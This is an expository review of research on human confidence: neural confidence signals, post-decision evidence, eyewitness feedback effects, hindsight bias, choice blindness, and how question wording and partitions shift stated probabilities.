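Participants in confidence studies often expect to be asked how sure they are. In research on how people value things, Lebreton and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by estimating confidence from the value ratings themselves. People are usually surer of extreme ratings, such as giving a painting 1 or 10, than of middling ones, such as 5, so the square of a rating's distance from the middle of the scale can serve as an estimate of confidence. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that also tracks value, followed this estimate even when participants gave no confidence ratings.

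De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had already found, in *Confidence in value-based choice*, that activity in this region during choices reflected both the comparison between the options and confidence in that comparison. Paris Brain Institute's *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system* reports a similar mixture of value and confidence in recordings from inside the brains of 36 people with epilepsy.

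The timing is clearer in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, in which 28 people accepted or refused offers of money that came with painful shocks. Activity in this region tracked an offer's value but not people's estimated confidence while they considered the offer, and the reverse when they committed to a decision.

These results suggest that the brain routinely registers something like confidence. But the researchers calculated "confidence" from value, so the region might be responding to how extreme an offer is, or how much it matters, rather than how sure the person feels. Brain scans that measure blood flow are also too slow to separate the moment of commitment from the few hundred milliseconds after it.

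### Signs of confidence after the choice

Electrodes on the scalp can separate brain activity during a choice from activity after it. Desender and colleagues review work on the *error positivity*, a wave that usually peaks between 200 and 600 milliseconds after a choice. It is larger after errors than after correct choices, builds up before people report a mistake, and is weak or absent when they don't notice the mistake. It also gets smaller as reported confidence rises. Desender and colleagues interpret it as the accumulation of evidence after the choice.

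Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, obtained more precise recordings from patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains to prepare for surgery. The analysis included 21 of the 24 patients. They watched moving dots, then moved a mouse to a target on the left or right. The researchers told them to start moving only after they had decided, and so took the start of the movement as the moment of choice. After clicking on the target, patients rated their confidence from 0 (sure they were wrong) to 100 (sure they were right).

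The researchers fitted accumulation models to the behaviour of 15 patients. For 13 of them, a two-stage model, in which evidence continued to accumulate after the choice, fitted better than a one-stage model, in which it stopped at the choice. On average, the best-fitting model read out confidence 0.30 seconds after the choice. But 13 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the one-stage model is just the two-stage model with the readout time fixed at zero. The two-stage model can adjust that time, so it should rarely fit worse. I find it more telling that patients with later readout times also discriminated better between their right and wrong answers (a correlation of 0.73), as we would expect from the table above.

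The patients began to move after 1.43 seconds on average and clicked after 2.89 seconds. A readout 0.30 seconds into the movement would therefore usually come after the choice but more than a second before the rating scale appeared, much like the signal in language models. However, the 0.30 seconds comes from fitting the model, and nobody observed a readout at that moment. The patients also knew a rating was coming.

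Electrodes in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, recorded activity that was related to confidence before the choice, but the relationship disappeared by the time the patient started to move. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, the relationship lasted well beyond the choice. No patient had enough suitable electrodes in both regions for a statistical comparison, so this contrast is tentative.

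Goueytes and colleagues also show why an early signal can be misleading. If confidence depended entirely on the total evidence 0.30 seconds after the choice, trials with a high total would tend to have had strong evidence earlier too. Researchers who sorted the trials by final rating would then find a difference before the choice, even though the brain had not yet computed confidence. In simulations, this sorting produced a pattern like the one in the pre-supplementary motor area. The same objection applies to the early signals in Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys, since the researchers sorted those trials by whether the monkey later opted out.

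In this experiment, the later signal could easily have been a correction based on evidence that the choice didn't use, because the dots stayed on the screen while the patients moved the mouse. On about 10% of trials, the patients changed course and clicked on the other target. Later signals are not always corrections of this kind, however.

In *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2024) instead removed the picture and varied what came next. Participants saw a face for 0.4 seconds and judged either which way it was looking or which of its eyes was darker. After every two judgements, they said which was more likely to be correct. When the cue to respond came 0.8 seconds after the face instead of 0.1 seconds, participants were worse at telling how reliable their darkness judgements were, but better at telling how reliable their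 gaze judgements were. A burst of visual noise after the face also made them worse at this in the darkness task, but not in the gaze task.

Balsdon and colleagues explain this by suggesting that confidence relies on what remains of the image after the decision, and that simple details such as contrast fade sooner than the direction of a gaze. Participants could not respond until the cue, so some may still have been deciding during the delay. But a general loss of information alone would not explain the result, because the researchers measured confidence relative to performance on the visual task.

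### How long people take to say how sure they are

Researchers have also timed confidence ratings to find out when confidence forms. If it is ready when the person chooses, she only has to report it, and a rating of "very sure" should take about as long as a rating of "unsure". If she is still accumulating evidence after choosing, the time may depend on that evidence. Baranski and Petrusic (1998), in *Probing the Locus of Confidence Judgments*, found that rating times varied with the level of confidence but did not simply rise or fall along the scale.

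Some two-stage theories predict that people give high confidence ratings faster than low ones. These theories assume that the second stage ends when the total evidence reaches a confidence bound, and that strong evidence for the choice reaches the "sure" bound quickly. Chen and Rahnev (2023) tested this prediction in *Confidence Response Times* and found that it held for some participants, while others were slower when they were more confident. People tended to be fastest with the rating they used most often. Chen and Rahnev concluded that the results challenged two-stage theories.

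Herregods, Vermeylen and Desender (2024), in *Flexible Relations Between Confidence and Confidence RTs in Post-Decisional Models of Confidence*, replied by fitting their own two-stage model to the same three sets of data. The model's second stage can start with a bias towards high or low confidence, and its two confidence bounds can close in at different speeds. The model reproduced both patterns in the data, with some participants faster when confident and others slower. Judging from the sizes of the groups they tested, the slower pattern appeared in roughly 540 of about 1,340 sets of ratings.

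The reply shows that not every two-stage model requires confident ratings to be fast. Herregods and colleagues accept that Pleskac and Busemeyer's model and the simplest version of their own do require this. Their fuller version also failed to reproduce the finding that people tend to give their most frequent rating fastest, which they attribute to practice in making that movement. But a model that can fit confident ratings being either faster or slower gets little support from fitting both patterns. And if practice can change rating times, the older finding that these times vary with confidence is weaker evidence of continued accumulation than it seemed. I don't think rating times can settle when confidence forms, and Herregods and colleagues say there is no strong evidence that it forms only after the decision.

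### Noticing that you were wrong

Confidence may draw on different information from the choice, whenever it forms. Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that people choose by comparing the evidence for the two sides but judge their confidence mostly by the evidence for the side they chose. If so, people should choose equally well with evidence of 20 against 15 (on an arbitrary scale) as with 10 against 5, because the difference is the same, but they should feel surer in the first case. The researchers' simulations matched data from several experiments better when confidence ignored the evidence for the rejected side.

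Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, treat confidence as an inference about one's own performance. In their second-order model, a person has two noisy internal samples of the same stimulus. One determines her choice, and she judges that choice by combining the other with her knowledge of what she chose and how reliable her choices usually are.

To see how this lets her detect an error, code rightward motion as +1 and leftward motion as −1, and give each sample independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. She chooses right whenever the first sample is above zero, which makes her correct 84% of the time. Suppose she has chosen right and the second sample is *c*. If left and right are equally common, the odds that she is correct are

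(0.84 / 0.16) × e^(2*c*).

If *c* is +0.5, she should be about 93% sure. If *c* is −0.5, it favours left, but she should still be 66% sure, because her choice of right is itself evidence for right. If *c* is −1.5, her confidence should fall to 21%, and she should realise she has probably made a mistake. If the two samples were identical, the second could never contradict the choice, so her confidence could never drop below 50%.

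People's ability to notice their mistakes does not show which of these theories is correct, because two-stage accumulation can detect errors just as well. A separate judgement has the practical advantage that it can use information about accuracy that doesn't indicate whether left or right is correct, such as how long the choice took or whether the person felt torn between the options.

Fleming and Daw's model also suggests that becoming surer of an answer because you gave it need not be rationalisation. If Ruth says Canberra, her choice may have drawn on a memory that is no longer available to her, in which case she is right to count the choice as some evidence for Canberra. She would be rationalising if she gave her answer more weight than its usual reliability justifies, or noticed only the facts that supported it.

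### From moving dots to capital cities and forecasts

Shadlen and Kiani (2013) argue that the mechanisms behind perceptual choices reveal principles of cognition in general. Their theory could extend to Ruth's answer. Her evidence would be a half-remembered map and a news report about the parliament instead of moving dots, and she would answer once it favoured Canberra strongly enough. Desender and colleagues list new information from memory as a possible source of evidence after a choice, so the photograph she remembers a moment later could raise her confidence in the same way as another second of watching the dots.

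The perceptual results show that a brain can have a graded signal related to confidence without anyone asking for a percentage, and that confidence can change between an answer and a request for it. So Ruth could have had some confidence without having a number in mind, and confidence she based on later evidence would not have to be an invention to satisfy the questioner.

But in the dots task, researchers can estimate the drift because they set the strength of the motion. They can't measure how strongly each of Ruth's memories favours Canberra, or tell whether a late memory continues the same search or starts a new one. She may also reason that capitals are often not the largest city, which would change her view of all the evidence at once. The perceptual experiments therefore don't show that she keeps a running total, even if one could describe the result.

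Extending these results to forecasts is even harder, because a forecaster may not have made an earlier choice for a confidence signal to accompany. If she did first choose a side, later evidence might affect her confidence much as it does in the two-stage theory, but it would arrive as news over several weeks. She might update a stored estimate with each report or work out a new one when asked. These experiments provide little evidence about which she does, because participants had to remember their choices for only a few seconds.

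## Do people remember how confident they were, or work it out again?

Outside the laboratory, people often have to report their confidence long after the event. A witness who picked a man out of a lineup in March may have to tell a court in October how sure she was at the time. By then she has probably learned whether he was the person the police suspected. If she can retrieve her earlier confidence, that news should not affect her answer.

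Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield tested this in 1998. Participants watched a video of a gunman and then tried to pick him out from a set of photographs that didn't include him, so everyone who chose a photograph was wrong. The experimenter told some of these witnesses "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was somebody else, and gave the rest no feedback. The witnesses then rated how certain they had been when they chose. Compared with witnesses who got no feedback, those told they were right remembered being more certain, and those told they were wrong remembered being less certain.

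Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, repeated the experiment with a percentage scale, which makes the size of the change easier to see. They showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man putting a large object into an air shaft, told them the object was a bomb, and asked them to pick him out of six photographs, none of which showed him. The table gives how certain, on average, the witnesses remembered being when they made the identification.

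| Feedback | Feedback and question at once | Feedback at once, question after two days | Feedback and question after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good, you identified the actual suspect" | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| The suspect was someone else | 49% | 45% | 37% |
| None | 37% | 44% | 44% (same group) |

Good news raised remembered certainty by about 30 percentage points on average. Bad news had no reliable effect this time. Witnesses who received good news also remembered having had a better view of the man and having paid more attention to his face, although the feedback came too late to change either. When Wells and colleagues asked these witnesses whether the feedback had influenced their certainty rating, 65% said no. Those who said no still gave much higher certainty ratings than the witnesses who had received bad news and also denied any influence (67% against 41%).

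*The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined the published studies, which had about 7,000 participants. A set of slides on the results, *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, reports that telling witnesses they were right raised their remembered certainty by 0.98 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve in both groups, a typical witness who was told she was right will report more certainty than about 84% of witnesses who were told nothing. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports that, in the same analysis, 29% of mistaken witnesses who were told they were right claimed to have been at least 80% confident, compared with 6% of those who received no feedback.

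Most of these participants knew that no one would go to prison because of their answers. But Wright and Skagerberg (2007), in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, found that feedback also affected 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom. Before these witnesses learned whether they had picked the police suspect, their answers to several questions about their memory reliably distinguished those who had from those who had picked someone else. So they had some useful information about their own memories when they made the identification.

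### Why an earlier rating protects the later report

In *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections* (1999), Wells and Bradfield tested 156 witnesses who had made false identifications. Before giving any feedback, they had some of the witnesses think privately for three minutes about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. Wells and colleagues report that this private reflection largely erased the effect of the feedback. Wells and Bradfield had already found in 1998 that asking for a certainty rating before the feedback protected a later rating from the feedback's influence.

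If the unprompted witnesses had already stored a number, they should have resisted the feedback as well as the prompted ones did. They didn't, so Wells and Bradfield concluded that witnesses infer their confidence when asked, using what they now know ("I picked the right man, so I must have been fairly sure"), rather than forming a memory of it as they go along.

The protection has other possible explanations. A witness may have had a graded sense of certainty that was already fading, and the three minutes may have preserved it. Smalarz notes that feedback affects mistaken witnesses more than accurate ones, as we would expect if recognising the culprit leaves a stronger signal. But accurate witnesses might also be better at reconstructing their confidence, because they can recall the culprit's face and find that it matches the photograph they chose.

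Witnesses who gave an early rating aloud or on paper may also have wanted to be consistent. Someone who has just told the experimenter 40% might be embarrassed to say 70% a few minutes later, even if she now feels that confident. This explanation is less convincing for witnesses who only thought about their confidence in private.

Some witnesses may have reported their present confidence when asked how confident they had been earlier. Semmler, Brewer and Wells (2004) asked for both past and present confidence after giving feedback and found that the two ratings did not differ. The witnesses may have misunderstood the question about the past, or understood it but had only their present confidence to go on.

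In an experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues (2009), which Smalarz describes, witnesses who rated their certainty before hearing the feedback were partly protected from its effect at first, but the effect returned after a week. These witnesses had certainly formed a number, and they reconstructed their confidence once they had lost it. Witnesses who were not asked for an early rating may also have formed a number and forgotten it, so the experiments are good evidence only that they cannot retrieve one.

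Two days without feedback did not protect witnesses in the way that three minutes of private thought did. Positive feedback given after the delay still produced an average of 71%, against 44% without it. Wells and colleagues had expected the delay to protect witnesses by giving them time to form their own opinions, but perhaps few of the students spent any of that time considering how sure they had been.

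Once witnesses had given a rating, they kept to it. Some participants answered the certainty question on both days, and their two ratings correlated at 0.94 if they had received no feedback and at 0.88 if they had received positive feedback. Those who had received positive feedback may have been remembering a number they had reconstructed using that feedback two days earlier.

Two further results suggest that witnesses use the feedback when they answer the question. In a 2007 experiment by Neuschatz and colleagues, some witnesses heard that they had picked the right man, and then that the experimenter said this to everybody. The second message reduced the effect of the first, which it shouldn't have done if the feedback had already replaced a stored level of confidence. Feedback also has practically no effect on estimates of how many seconds the culprit was in view or how far away he was.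 Witnesses can infer from having picked the right man that they were sure, but they can't infer a particular time or distance.

### Remembering a forecast after the event

A witness may never have put a number on her confidence. In research on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to remember an earlier judgement as closer to the truth than it was, participants usually write down a number before they learn the answer. Researchers can then test whether they still remember it afterwards.

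The bias affects confidence in answers to factual questions like Ruth's. In a 1977 study by Baruch Fischhoff, described by Blank and colleagues, people learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, not China. They then remembered being more confident in that answer than they had been.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had found the same thing with forecasts. In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, they asked students in Israel to give a probability for each of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States opening a permanent diplomatic mission in Peking. They used a similar list for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. The students didn't know they would be asked about their forecasts again.

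Two weeks to several months later, the researchers asked them to give the same probabilities again. If they couldn't remember a figure, they were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. They then marked which outcomes they believed had occurred.

For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered figures that were too high. For events they thought had not happened, 57% mostly remembered figures that were too low, which is not clearly different from half. Remembering figures that were too high for events thought to have happened was more common after several months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%), but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

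Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical remembered figure for each original figure. With *x* as the original forecast in per cent, the remembered forecast was

54 + 0.37*x* for events the student believed had happened, and

7 + 0.63*x* for events the student believed had not happened.

So a student who had originally said 40% would typically remember about 69% if the event happened and 32% if it didn't.

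Some of that 37-point gap could have appeared without hindsight. Most of the events that happened had looked likely in advance. A student who gave only 40% to an outcome that most of her classmates expected would probably have given a higher figure on a second attempt, even before Nixon left Washington. Fischhoff and Beyth had no group that recalled its forecasts before learning the outcomes, so their lines can't separate the two causes. An earlier experiment they describe makes a better comparison. Some participants learned how an event had turned out and had to answer as if they didn't know. They gave the reported outcome a higher probability than people who really didn't know.

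### Separating recollection from reconstruction

Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to remember their figures if they could and reconstruct them if they couldn't, so the results mix memory and reconstruction. In 1998, Edgar Erdfelder and Axel Buchner published a model that estimates how much each contributes.

The model is designed for questions with numerical answers. Suppose a participant guesses that Agatha Christie wrote 54 detective stories, and later learns that the answer is 66. When the experimenter asks for her original guess, she first tries to recollect it. If she succeeds, she says 54. If she fails, she makes a new estimate, which may be biased towards 66. Other questions, whose answers she never learns, serve as a comparison.

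Researchers then count how often the recalled figure matches the original exactly, how often it falls between the original and the right answer, and how often it falls elsewhere. Exact matches indicate how often people recollect their guesses. If there are fewer exact matches when people have seen the right answer, knowing the answer has interfered with recollection, which *Age differences in hindsight bias* calls *recollection bias*. If the figures that don't match are closer to the right answer than on the comparison questions, there is *reconstruction bias*.

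We can apply the same idea to a forecaster who gave a government a 40% chance of falling and then saw it fall. Say she has a 0.3 chance of recollecting her figure, and otherwise reconstructs it as 60%. Her average report will be

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54.

She never says 54%. Suppose also that if she hadn't known the outcome, she would have been just as likely to remember 40%, but would have reconstructed it as 50% when she didn't remember.

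| What knowing the outcome changes | Chance of recollecting 40% | Reconstructed figure | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (outcome unknown) | 0.3 | 50% | 47% |
| Reconstruction only | 0.3 | 60% | 54% |
| Recollection only | 0.2 | 50% | 48% |
| Both | 0.2 | 60% | 56% |

Biased reconstruction raises the average by seven points, while loss of recollection alone raises it by one. The share of exact matches falls from 30% to 20% only when knowing the outcome affects recollection.

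Erdfelder and Buchner found firm evidence only for reconstruction bias. Learning the answer changed the figures people produced when they couldn't remember their own, but it did not clearly make their own figures harder to remember. But Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias*, say that in more recent applications of the model, older adults were more susceptible than younger ones to both kinds of bias.

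The model is harder to apply to probabilities than to the Agatha Christie example, because people prefer round percentages and will often reconstruct their original figure by chance. If one in ten of the forecaster's reconstructions came out at exactly 40%, she would match her forecast 37% of the time but recollect it only 30% of the time.

### Knowledge that changes with the outcome

Fischhoff and Beyth discuss *anchoring* as a possible reason why a reconstructed figure moves towards the outcome. In anchoring, the person starts from what she now knows to be true and doesn't adjust far enough away from it. In 2000, Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer suggested instead that someone who can't remember her judgement repeats the reasoning that originally led to it, but learning the outcome has changed what she takes the facts to be.

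Suppose Ruth vaguely remembers a planned town with a parliament and thinks it may be Canberra. When she learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia, she becomes surer that this was the town she had in mind. If a friend then asks how sure she was before, she goes through the same considerations again, finds the memory more convincing than it used to be, and says 90%. On this account, learning the answer affects her number only indirectly, by strengthening the memory she uses to work it out, and she can't easily set aside what she has learned.

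In Hoffrage and colleagues' experiments, people's beliefs about the relevant facts did shift towards the feedback, and helping them retrieve what they had known earlier reduced the bias. The model also accounted for about three-quarters of the cases in which a recalled judgement moved, including some in which it moved away from the right answer, which simple anchoring would not predict. But the remaining quarter must have had some other cause, and the model is easiest to test when the experimenter knows which facts people are using, which we rarely know about a forecaster. The explanation is compatible with Erdfelder and Buchner's findings, since it concerns what people do after recollection has failed.

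Learning from an outcome is often reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of red and blue balls, from which someone draws a ball and puts it back each time. The first four draws produce two of each colour, and the fifth ball is blue. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the probability of drawing blue was 50% before the fifth draw and is 4/7, or about 57%, after it. A person who now says 57% has learned correctly from the draw, and is wrong only if she says that 57% was her estimate before she saw the fifth ball.

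The same distinction applies to the witness who hears that she picked the suspect. She may be right to feel surer, but a jury that takes her new figure as her confidence at the lineup will count the police's suspicion twice, once from the police and once from her. Smalarz describes an experiment in which people watched videos of witnesses testifying. When the witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When the witnesses had received confirming feedback, viewers believed about 63% of both groups.

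### Explanations invented after a choice

Witnesses who deny that feedback influenced them are wrong about the cause of their own answers. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that this kind of error is common. In their best-known demonstration, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and 40% chose the pair on the far right while only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using general ideas about why someone would make them, much as an onlooker would.

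Critics have questioned what the shoppers could have been expected to know. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that the effect of position is visible only across many shoppers, while each shopper saw one display and made one choice. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggested that position may not have directly caused the choice. If people looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, they were correct to deny that its position was their reason for choosing it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued more generally that people can report fairly accurately what they were attending to if someone asks soon enough, but that asking them *why* they did something invites them to speculate.

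Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the switches, even counting those they said only afterwards that they had noticed. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details found only in the wrong photograph, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

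Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to object. Others may have forgotten which of two similar faces they had chosen a few seconds earlier, and described the one in their hand because they had been asked about it. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some memory of that choice remained.

These experiments are mainly about the reasons people give, and a person can report her confidence accurately while being wrong about the reasons for it. Ruth might have a stored signal of about 70% for Canberra, report it accurately, and then attribute it to a geography lesson she never had. The invented lesson would be relevant to where the 70% came from only if she had used it to arrive at that figure.

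One choice blindness result comes closer to measuring confidence. Independent raters judged how certain participants sounded, and explanations of switched choices scored about the same as explanations of real ones. But sounding sure of a reason is different from giving a probability that an answer is correct, and there is no correct answer about which face is more attractive. A test of confidence would have to switch a factual answer, for example by changing Ruth's "Canberra" to "Sydney".

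Choosing something also doesn't seem to be enough to make people sure of it. The students in Wells and colleagues' experiment had all picked the wrong man, and the experimenter had encouraged the reluctant ones to pick somebody. Those who received no feedback said they had been about 40% sure. If people simply produced a number to justify what they had done, these students should have claimed to be confident.

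## Do people have a probability in mind before they are asked for one?

Statisticians who wanted to use expert opinion in their calculations faced this question early. In 1967 Robert Winkler asked students to describe their beliefs about unknown proportions in four ways, including stating probabilities directly and saying how they would revise their opinion after seeing an imagined sample. The same student's answers often implied different probabilities depending on the method. Winkler warned that people have no "built-in" prior distribution (a set of probabilities for the possible values of a quantity before new data arrive) for statisticians to collect. They have knowledge that takes careful thought to express in numbers, and how they are questioned may affect how they think about the problem.

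Baruch Fischhoff asked a similar question about values, such as how much cleaner air is worth to someone, in his 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* The possible answers range from people already holding a value for almost anything a researcher might ask about to people holding a few basic values and deriving the rest when asked. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes growing support for the view that people often construct preferences when asked for them. One reason is that equivalent questions can produce opposite answers. For example, many people prefer a good chance of a small prize to a small chance of a large one, but ask a higher price to sell the second bet.

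On Winkler's view, an expert may still know a lot that bears on the question. Ruth may know about the planned town, the parliament and the size of Sydney without ever having combined these facts into a degree of confidence. The dispute is about whether people combine what they know in this way before anyone asks them for a probability.

### Judgements formed on arrival and judgements made from memory

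Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that whether people already have a judgement in mind when asked depends on what they were doing when they received the information. Suppose Ruth reads a newspaper profile of a new minister to judge whether he will last the year. She can adjust her opinion with each paragraph, so by the end she has one that no longer depends on remembering what she read. Hastie and Park call this an *on-line* judgement. If she reads it to check the spelling and a colleague then asks about the minister's prospects, she has to build a *memory-based* judgement from whatever she can recall.

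Recall helps to distinguish memory-based judgements from on-line ones. People making a memory-based judgement rely on the facts they can recall, so those who remember mostly favourable facts should judge favourably. In an on-line judgement, people use each fact as it arrives, including facts they later forget, so the judgement need not match what they remember. Hastie and Park found direct correlations between recall and judgement in memory-based tasks, and usually little relationship in on-line tasks.

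Neither result is conclusive by itself. Someone who formed a good opinion of the minister on-line may more easily recall facts that agree with it, which would produce a correlation even though the judgement came first. A missing correlation can also mislead. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, pointed out that most of the evidence that memory and judgement are independent came from asking people to recall the original information, which may not be what they had in mind when they judged. When he used a measure based on what participants generated themselves, he found a relationship between memory and judgement that the usual recall measure did not detect. Some judgements that researchers had classed as on-line may therefore have been memory-based.

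The experimenter's instructions can affect whether people form a judgement on-line, as they receive information, or later from memory. McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) had participants read statements about the behaviour of individuals and groups. Participants who were trying to form an impression judged on-line, while those who were checking whether the statements were comprehensible judged from memory. Participants whose instructions favoured neither judged on-line more for individuals than for groups. So people sometimes form a judgement without being asked for one, and they do so more readily about some things than about others.

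These were impressions of people rather than probabilities, but the distinction probably applies to forecasters too. An analyst who has followed a government for months to judge whether it will survive may already have a well-developed opinion when asked. A colleague who read the same reports to summarise the government's tax policy may have to form one from scratch. The answer may also vary among the analyst's own forecasts, since she may have thought hard about whether the government will fall but never considered whether it will fall before March.

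### When the description changes the probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler collected evidence that people's probabilities change when a question describes the same event differently. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, which they call its *support*. If *s*(H) is the support for one description and *s*(A) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of H is

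*s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A)).

Suppose "the government will fall by Christmas" has a support of 4 for our forecaster and "it will survive" has 6. She will say 40%. If the question instead lists a lost vote, a resignation and any other cause, which have supports of 2, 2 and 1.5 for her, the total for falling is 5.5, so she will say 5.5 / 11.5, or 48%. Tversky and Koehler call listing the causes separately *unpacking*. It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them give more weight to ones they had already considered. Unpacking the alternative should have the opposite effect, so a list of ways the government might survive would bring her answer below 40%.

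Doctors show the effect in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All knew the probabilities should add up to 100%. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one.

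A second group, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
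| Total | 164% |

The four outcomes cover every possibility, and the physicians were randomly assigned which outcome to judge. If they already had coherent probabilities for how long the patient would live, the average estimates for the four outcomes should add up to about 100%.

Perhaps the physicians took the question as a hint that the outcome was a serious possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues think this explains only part of the excess, because they had told the physicians that others were judging different outcomes. They also gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half for the chance that the man would survive his stay and half for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If people simply exaggerated whatever the question mentioned, this total should also have been well above 100%.

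Wording can also affect actions. In another of their experiments, 32% of medical students recommended a brain scan for a patient with fever and headache when the description mentioned several serious diagnoses along with sinusitis, but only 20% did when it mentioned sinusitis alone. Ramsey's measure of belief, which relies on what people are prepared to do, may therefore vary with the description too.

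### When the categories change the probability

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that the probabilities people give also depend on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. They propose that people start by giving every category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. An event therefore gains probability when the analyst splits it into more categories. People who knew more about the subject were less susceptible, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed the effect.

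The wording of a question can change which possibilities people consider, even if the question lists none. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 50%. Someone asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday may think of seven days and start from 14%. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. The average answer was 32% with the first wording and 27% with the second. When the event covered five of the seven days, so that counting days gave a higher starting point than yes or no, the second wording gave the higher average, 67% compared with 57%.

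The effects were mostly smaller than in the original experiments, and there was no effect for a question about business. Wording also made no clear difference when participants chose between two payments, one of which depended on an uncertain event. But participants who had read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter gave him a 60% chance of an offer when the wording was yes-or-no and 48% when it compared him with the other candidates. So the starting point can matter even when people have some relevant information.

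### Could the belief stay the same while the number changes?

A person could hold a stable belief and still convert it into a number in a way that depends on the question, so these experiments don't show that people had nothing stored. Clemen and Ulu describe a model of such a conversion in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, in which a judged probability combines the underlying support for an event with a term that treats all the categories as equally likely.

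In a simple version, let *p* be the forecaster's belief, *w* the weight she gives to equal shares, and *n* the number of categories, of which the event occupies *k*. She reports

(1 − *w*)*p* + *w**k*/*n*.

Suppose her belief that the government will fall is fixed at 40% and *w* is 0.3. With two categories, "falls" and "survives", she reports (0.7 × 40%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 43% for "falls". If the analyst splits "falls" into three categories and leaves "survives" as one, her total for "falls" rises to (0.7 × 40%) + (0.3 × 75%) = 50.5%, although her belief is still 40%. Knowledge could reduce this effect simply by making *w* smaller.

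The Stanford doctors' answers provide a rough test of this explanation. Gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy each occupied one category on both lists, so the equal shares cancel when we subtract one probability from the other. With fixed beliefs and a fixed *w*, the gap should have been the same on both lists. If the averages added up to 100% as instructed, ectopic pregnancy received 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one, which puts gastroenteritis 12 points ahead on the short list and 1 point ahead on the long one. With about 30 doctors in each group, some of that change could be chance. But it looks as though the extra diagnoses took probability mainly from gastroenteritis, which we would expect if reading "appendicitis" made doctors reconsider what was wrong with the patient.

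Some judgements are even harder to reconcile with a stable belief. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", or would have "n" as their sixth letter. The typical estimates were about 13 and 5. Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so there cannot be more words of the first kind than the second. A coherent set of stored frequencies, converted into numbers in a consistent way, would not produce this reversal. People evidently searched for examples, and "ing" makes them easier to find.

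Even this shows only that people had no usable frequency for those two patterns, which hardly anyone would have had a reason to count. An analyst who has spent months studying one government is in a different position. To test whether she has a stable belief, researchers could vary the wording of the question and check whether her probabilities for several outcomes stay in the same order. If the order holds, a shift in all the probabilities is only weak evidence that she had nothing in mind before she was asked.

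### Confidence from how easily an answer comes

People can also build confidence from cues that have little to do with the facts. Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay (1993) had participants read a list of words before a general knowledge test. Before being asked for Buffalo Bill's surname, which is Cody, some participants had read a related but wrong name, such as Hickok. Recently reading a wrong answer like this made people more likely to give it, quicker to give it and more confident that it was right.

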